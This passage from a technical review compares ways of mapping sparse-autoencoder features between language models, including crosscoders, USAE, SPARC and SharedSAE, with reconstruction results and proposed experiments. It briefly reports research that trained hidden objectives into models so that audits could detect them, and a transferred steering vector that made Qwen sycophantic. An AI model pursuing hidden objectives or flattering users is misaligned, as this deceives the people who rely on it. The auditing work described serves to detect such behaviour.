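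The true figure, which no study described here measured, could be higher, because features that both models represent clearly may also be the ones that reappear. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that dictionaries can behave alike without containing the same features, so checking that a retrained map predicts equally well would not be enough. A fair test should also allow for one latent splitting into several. The transport plans of Suvorikova and colleagues can divide a latent this way, so they might stay stable even when the best one-to-one pairs change.

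Differences between dictionaries can affect a map even when both dictionaries come from the same model. In *Beyond Top Words*, a paper on topic modeling, Joh and Yu (2026) fitted affine maps between the latents of differently sized dictionaries, all from one text-embedding model. On three collections of documents, maps from larger to smaller dictionaries generally had lower relative error than maps in the other direction. The median difference was about 0.1 for each collection, though the uncertainty range for one of them included zero.

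Joh and Yu caution that their maps do not establish one-to-one matches, but their result is still a useful baseline for maps between models. If a map from model A's latents to model B's works better than the reverse, the difference may come from the sizes of the dictionaries rather than from the models.

### All four combinations

The input and output of a map can each be sparse or dense. No known study compares all four combinations on the same models and text.

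| Source | Target | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | Activations | Bello and colleagues; Lee and colleagues; the stitching experiments of Chen and colleagues |
| Latents | Activations | Bello and colleagues |
| Activations | Latents | No test between independently trained models |
| Latents | Latents | Lan and colleagues and Bangachev and colleagues, without a predictive map; Joh and Yu, within one model |

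The closest example of a map from activations to a sparse target is in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). The researchers connected an ordinary transformer to one in which most weights are zero, using a linear map that keeps only the largest outputs. But they trained the weight-sparse transformer and the maps together to make the two models match, so the result cannot show whether separately trained models have matching features.

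A direct comparison could use Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, which share a tokenizer and already have dictionaries:

1. Fit all four maps on the same text and test them on other text. Where the target is sparse, turn the predicted latents back into activations with B's decoder, so that every map has to predict the same thing.
2. Repeat the sparse maps with random encoder directions, keeping the number of latents and L0 the same. This shows how much of any gain comes from extra weights and a nonlinear step.
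3. Feed the ordinary map A's reconstructions instead of its activations. This shows how much the dictionary loses at the source end.
4. Measure how much of each latent's effect goes to one partner, and compare this with the overlaps within B's dictionary.
5. Carry several hundred concepts through each map, steer B with them, and compare the results with B's own steering vectors and with random directions.
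6. Retrain both dictionaries from several random seeds and count how many pairs survive.

The fourth step should include the ordinary map, because researchers can describe it with the same two dictionaries after fitting it. If it predicts as well as a map fitted to latents, and its table of latents is as easy to read, there is no reason to build the dictionaries into the map. If the trained dictionaries beat both the ordinary map and the random directions, the features themselves must be contributing to the improvement. The result could also differ between the two ends of the map. For example, latents at the source might improve prediction by removing interference, while latents at the target might make the map easier to read but less accurate.

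## One dictionary trained on several models

Instead of training a dictionary for each model and matching latents afterwards, researchers can train one dictionary on several models at once. Each latent then has a single number but its own encoder and decoder direction in every model. To predict model B's activation y from model A's activation x, we compute the strengths with A's encoder and add up B's decoder directions:

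ŷ = bᴮ + c₁(x)d₁ᴮ + c₂(x)d₂ᴮ + …

The source direction of latent i is its encoder direction in A, and its target direction is its decoder direction in B. The two directions share the index i, so nobody has to search for the pairing. However, training could give the same index to two directions that represent different things.

### The crosscoder

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder. It computes one strength for each latent from both models together, and both decoders use it:

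- strength: cᵢ = ReLU(eᵢᴬ · x + eᵢᴮ · y + sᵢ)
- reconstructions: x̂ = bᴬ + c₁d₁ᴬ + … and ŷ = bᴮ + c₁d₁ᴮ + …

The loss is the sum of the two squared errors and a penalty of λcᵢ(‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖) for each latent. If a latent does not help reconstruct B, training can lower the penalty by shrinking its direction in B to zero. The relative lengths of the two directions should therefore show whether a latent belongs to both models or only one.

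Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it was fine-tuned from. The latents formed three clear groups by the relative lengths of their decoder vectors in the two models, with 4,000 to 5,000 exclusive to each model and the rest shared. Almost all the shared latents had similar directions in the two models, but a few thousand had unrelated or even opposed directions. Most of the exclusive latents were not immediately interpretable.

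A crosscoder helps with comparing models, but it does not map model A's activation to model B's. It computes the feature strengths from both activations, so its prediction of B's activation depends partly on that activation itself.

### Who selects and who reconstructs

Two later methods, first developed for vision and multimodal models, use different rules. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) introduced USAE, which picks one model at random for each training batch. That model's encoder selects the latents and sets their strengths, and every model's decoder reconstructs that decoder's own model's activations from this code. In *SPARC* (2025), all the models select one set of latents together, but each model keeps its own strengths.

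SharedSAE, which Ognev and colleagues published in September 2026, is closest to SPARC. It changes how the models jointly select latents and also trains each model to select them on its own.

| Method | Which model selects the latents | What each decoder reconstructs from |
|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder | All models together | One common code |
| USAE | One random model per batch | The selecting model's code |
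| SPARC | All models together | Its own model's code and the other models' codes |
| SharedSAE | All models together, or one random model | Its own model's code and the other models' codes, rescaled |

### How SharedSAE works

Ognev and colleagues used Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, which have four different tokenizers. One tokenizer may treat "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9". The researchers therefore go through each text in all four models at once. If the next tokens spell the same text, they count as a match. Otherwise, the researchers keep adding the next token to whichever model's piece of text is shortest until all four pieces are identical. They keep each model's activation at the last token of its piece. About 93% of matches needed only one token per model.

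A training step then works as follows:

1. Each model's encoder computes a strength for each of the 32,768 latents.
2. Each model's list of strengths is divided by its length, and the lists are added together. The 128 latents with the highest totals become active in every model.
3. Each decoder reconstructs its own model's activation from that model's original strengths.
4. Each decoder also reconstructs its model's activation from every other model's strengths, after rescaling them to the length of its own model's code.
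5. Training reduces the errors from steps 3 and 4, with the usual additional loss for dead latents.

Dividing by the length matters because typical activation lengths in the four models differ by up to three orders of magnitude. Suppose two models give three latents the strengths (300, 200, 0) and (0, 2, 3), and only one latent can be active. Adding the raw values selects the first latent, which has zero strength in the second model. Dividing each list by its length first gives totals of about 0.83, 1.11 and 0.83, which selects the second latent, which has nonzero strength in both models. Without this step, Gemma contributed 93% of the summed strength.

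On half of the training steps, one randomly chosen model selects the 128 latents for all four. This prepares each model to work alone after training. When Gemma selected latents alone, its reconstruction score was 0.727 with this training and 0.155 without it.

### Reconstruction within and between models

The table gives average explained variance on text held out from training. The last column gives the median correlation between a latent's strengths in two models when latents are selected separately for each model. For the separate dictionaries, the correlation is between each latent and its best match.

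| Method | Own activations, selecting alone | Own activations, selecting together | Other models' activations | Correlation, selecting alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate dictionaries | 0.831 | – | – | 0.43 |
| SharedSAE | 0.803 | 0.799 | 0.749 | 0.79 |
| USAE | 0.760 | – | 0.640 | 0.00 |
| SPARC | 0.613 | 0.732 | 0.663 | 0.00 |

Sharing a dictionary therefore reduces the explained variance by about 3%. It affects the models' predictions even less. Relative to replacing the activations with their average, SharedSAE recovered 95.7% of the loss and the separate dictionaries recovered 96.3%.

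The cross-model figure of 0.749 is somewhat inflated because the rescaling in step 4 uses the length of the target model's code, which would not be available in a real prediction. In an earlier, smaller experiment, replacing this length with a learned constant for each model lowered cross-model explained variance from 0.602 to 0.545.

The same advantage affects the comparison with affine maps. Ognev and colleagues trained a dictionary for only eight passes over the data and report an average cross-model explained variance of 0.726, against 0.610 for a regularized affine map between the activations. The dictionary did better in all 12 combinations of source and target, by 0.085 to 0.179. But the affine map was not given the target's length and had no nonlinear encoder, so the comparison does not isolate the value of sparse features.

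Another test removed the first of these advantages. One model selected the latents by itself, a second model's decoder turned the code into an activation using a fixed scale for the pair, and the second model finished the computation. This recovered 92% to 96% of the loss, compared with 95% to 97% for the second model's own code. But the KL divergence from the second model's normal predictions was roughly twice as large as with its own code.

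The researchers also tested whether each latent maps mainly to its counterpart. A map that only rescaled each latent explained 69% to 74% of the variance in the other model's code, while linear maps that could mix latents explained 66% to 70%. A dense linear map can represent any rescaling map, so its lower score must come from errors in fitting its many extra weights. Still, mixing latents showed no benefit in this experiment.

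### Agreement that training creates

SharedSAE's training loss rewards agreement between models, so agreement measured afterwards partly reflects how well training minimized that loss. Selecting the same latents for both models can produce a high correlation on its own. Suppose a latent is active in both models on the same 1% of tokens, but its strengths in the two models are unrelated on those tokens, each with a standard deviation of half its average. The correlation over all tokens is still about 0.80, because both strengths are zero on the other 99%.

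Letting each model select latents separately removes this effect. When the models selected together, the median correlation was 0.94 for SPARC and 0.90 for SharedSAE. When they selected separately, it fell to zero for SPARC and 0.79 for SharedSAE. SPARC's Gemma encoder used about 7,700 latents and its OLMo encoder about 31,000, and most of the extra latents were rare ones on which the models disagreed. The models agreed more on the commonly used latents. Pairs that included Gemma covered only those, and their median was 0.74 to 0.77. SPARC and USAE had also trained for less time in this comparison than in the reconstruction tests.

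In SharedSAE, when each of the four models was used alone, about 59 of the 128 latents selected on a typical token were the same across models, compared with about three expected by chance. Its median correlation was 0.79, slightly above the 0.77 the researchers found by matching two separately trained dictionaries for the same Qwen model.

Selecting alone does not undo the effect of training with cross-reconstruction, so the researchers also trained a version without step 4. One model's code then explained only 4% of the variance in another's activations, down from 60%, and the correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.70. Decoding one model's code in another therefore depends heavily on training for it. The ability is still real, because it holds on new text and the loss could not produce it unless the models' activations contained much of the same information. But it does not show that the latents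 match units that each model uses.

### Whether descriptions carry over

Written descriptions offer a more independent test because the training loss never uses them. Ognev and colleagues sampled 100 latents, had a language model write one description for each from the latent's top examples, and scored the descriptions on separate text. About 17% of the descriptions scored at least 0.9 in at least one model for clarity, which measures how specific and unambiguous a description is. Those descriptions averaged 0.85 across the models. Good descriptions therefore mostly work across models, but most latents did not get a good one, and the same was true with separate dictionaries.

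In another test, the researchers described each of 90 latents four times, using examples from a different model each time. The four descriptions agreed for 88 of the latents. The sample favored widely used latents with high correlations, so it does not represent the whole dictionary.

A latent can have the same meaning in two models but different effects. When the researchers strengthened a latent in two models, the lists of the 30 tokens it promoted most had a median overlap of 0.19, compared with zero for mismatched latents. This somewhat understates the similarity because it misses translations. For instance, a latent for geological layers promoted "sedimentary" in Gemma and the equivalent Chinese words in Qwen. In steering tests on 12 latents, those for broad topics often moved all four models toward the topic, while those that detected particular tokens, such as month names, never did.

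The decoder directions themselves agreed only weakly, with an SVCCA score of 0.34 against 0.17 for shuffled pairs. A single linear map would therefore probably not convert all of one model's decoder directions into those with the same feature numbers in another model.

### Adding a model to a finished dictionary

To add a new model, the researchers leave the existing models' encoders and decoders unchanged and train only the new model's encoder and decoder. The existing models select the latents on half of the training steps, and the new model selects them on the other half. The researchers tested this method by leaving out each of the four models in turn and adding it later. When only the added model selected the latents, the shared dictionary explained 97% to 98% as much of the variance in that model's activations as the model's own separate dictionary did.

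The method also worked for Qwen3.5-2B, in which three-quarters of the blocks use a different kind of attention. Its explained variance was 0.779 when it selected the latents alone, but only 0.349 if the existing models had always selected them during training.

Other methods fit fewer parameters to add a model. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) uses a linear map, usually a Procrustes fit, to connect the new model to a space whose concepts are already labeled. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) trains a dictionary on a panel of models and fits only a decoder for the new one. Ognev and colleagues tried their own versions of these two methods to add Gemma to SharedSAE. The versions explained 69% and 80% as much variance as a separate dictionary, compared with 98% for a new encoder and decoder.

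Reference atlases, however, use reconstruction error (whatever the panel's latents fail to explain) as a sign of something unusual in the new model. The researchers trained three hidden objectives into each of two models, a Mistral and a Qwen. In all six cases, the latent for the hidden objective ranked first among those describing the error.

Another option is to align the models before looking for sparse features. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) uses adapters to map each model's activations into a common dense space, where a single sparse autoencoder finds the features. The autoencoder explained 86% to 87% of the variance for the four models it was trained on and 89% for OLMo. These figures measure variance within the common space, so they don't count any information lost by the adapters.

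### Shared latents that look exclusive

A shared dictionary can also hide features that the models have in common. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that the crosscoder's L1 penalty can make a latent look exclusive to a chat model when the base model has the feature too. They identified two causes.

The first is complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature has strength 2 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model. The penalty applies to each model's contribution separately, so with λ = 1 it reduces each strength by up to 0.5, as in the earlier shrinkage example. The strength falls to 1.5 in the chat model and to 0 in the base model.

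The second is latent decoupling. If a feature has strength 1 in both models, one shared latent incurs a penalty of 2λ. Two exclusive latents, one for each model, reconstruct the activations equally well and also incur 2λ, so the loss is the same either way. BatchTopK favors the shared latent because it requires one active latent instead of two.

To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues found the multiple of a supposedly chat-only latent's contribution that best fits the base model's activations, then divided it by the best multiple for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means that the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it. Repeating the test on the base model's reconstruction and on its reconstruction error separates the two causes. Decoupling leaves the feature in the reconstruction, while complete shrinkage leaves it in the error.

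On the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, an L1 crosscoder found 3,176 chat-only latents, most of which failed this test. A BatchTopK crosscoder found fewer, but most of them passed. The researchers then took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents that looked most chat-specific by relative length. They added the top and bottom halves separately to the base model's activations and let the chat model finish the computation. The top half closed 50% of the gap between the two models' predictions at the start of a response, and the bottom half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, relative length did not identify the important latents. The three clear groups in Claude 3 Sonnet could therefore be partly a product of the loss.

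In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025) found another problem with exclusive latents, which were active about ten times as often as shared ones and in many cases polysemantic. The researchers traced this to competition for space in the dictionary. A shared latent lowers the error in two models, so when latents are scarce, an exclusive one has to cover several features to be equally useful. When the researchers made about 10,000 of the 250,000 latents identical in both models and cut the penalty on them by 80% to 90%, these latents absorbed much of the common activity, and the exclusive ones became active less often and easier to interpret.

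### Models with different architectures

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserved some latents for each model from the start. A reserved latent reads from and writes to only one model. On artificial data, this design recovered more of the features exclusive to one model than an ordinary crosscoder did, but it usually gave more false positives.

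They applied it to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Qwen's reserved latents included one for narratives aligned with the Chinese Communist Party, and Llama's included one for American exceptionalism. Steering with each latent strongly changed its own model's answers but had almost no effect on the other's. When they compared two other models, they found a latent in GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals on copyright grounds, a difference they had not been looking for. Most of the reserved latents did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behavior, so they recommend the method only as a first screening.

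To check whether a latent was exclusive to one model, Jiralerspong and Bricken used a linear map to transfer its direction to the other model, steered both models and had a language model compare the results. They scored the latent as more exclusive when the two models behaved less similarly. But low similarity could also mean that the map transfers that direction badly, as Chen and colleagues' maps did with Greek. Jiralerspong and Bricken call the score a proxy and claim only that the other model has no direct linear counterpart to the latent, not that it lacks the concept.

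The shared latents also let the researchers transfer a steering vector from one model to the other. They found the latents whose directions in Llama were most similar to a vector for sycophancy, then averaged the same latents' directions in Qwen, weighted by similarity. The new vector made Qwen sycophantic in much the same way, although no single latent's direction was close to the original vector.

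Other designs also separate shared features from exclusive ones. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) combines one decoder for all models with a private decoder for each. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adapts the crosscoder to models fine-tuned on a narrow task. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) describes a crosscoder that replaces single latents with blocks of several numbers. This crosscoder often put a feature exclusive to one model in the same block as an unrelated feature exclusive to the other. An ordinary crosscoder avoids this error because both decoders multiply the same single number.

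### Training across random seeds

The latents in a shared dictionary depend on the training run. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained five versions of their dictionary that differed in random seed or in the number of reserved latents. The latent for Communist Party narratives appeared in all five and the one for American exceptionalism in four, but each of the narrower political latents appeared in only two or three. Three SharedSAE runs with different seeds differed by at most 0.003 in explained variance, but this does not show that they learned the same latents.

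No known study has trained one dictionary on several copies of a language model that differ only in their random seeds. Joint training would give the copies a common numbering of latents, but the unstable latents that Gerasimov and colleagues found might remain just as arbitrary. In the earlier example of the days of the week, a shared dictionary could place its latents at matching points on both models' circles, and another training run could rotate them on both circles together. The models would agree perfectly after each run, so detecting the rotation would require retraining the shared dictionary and comparing the results.
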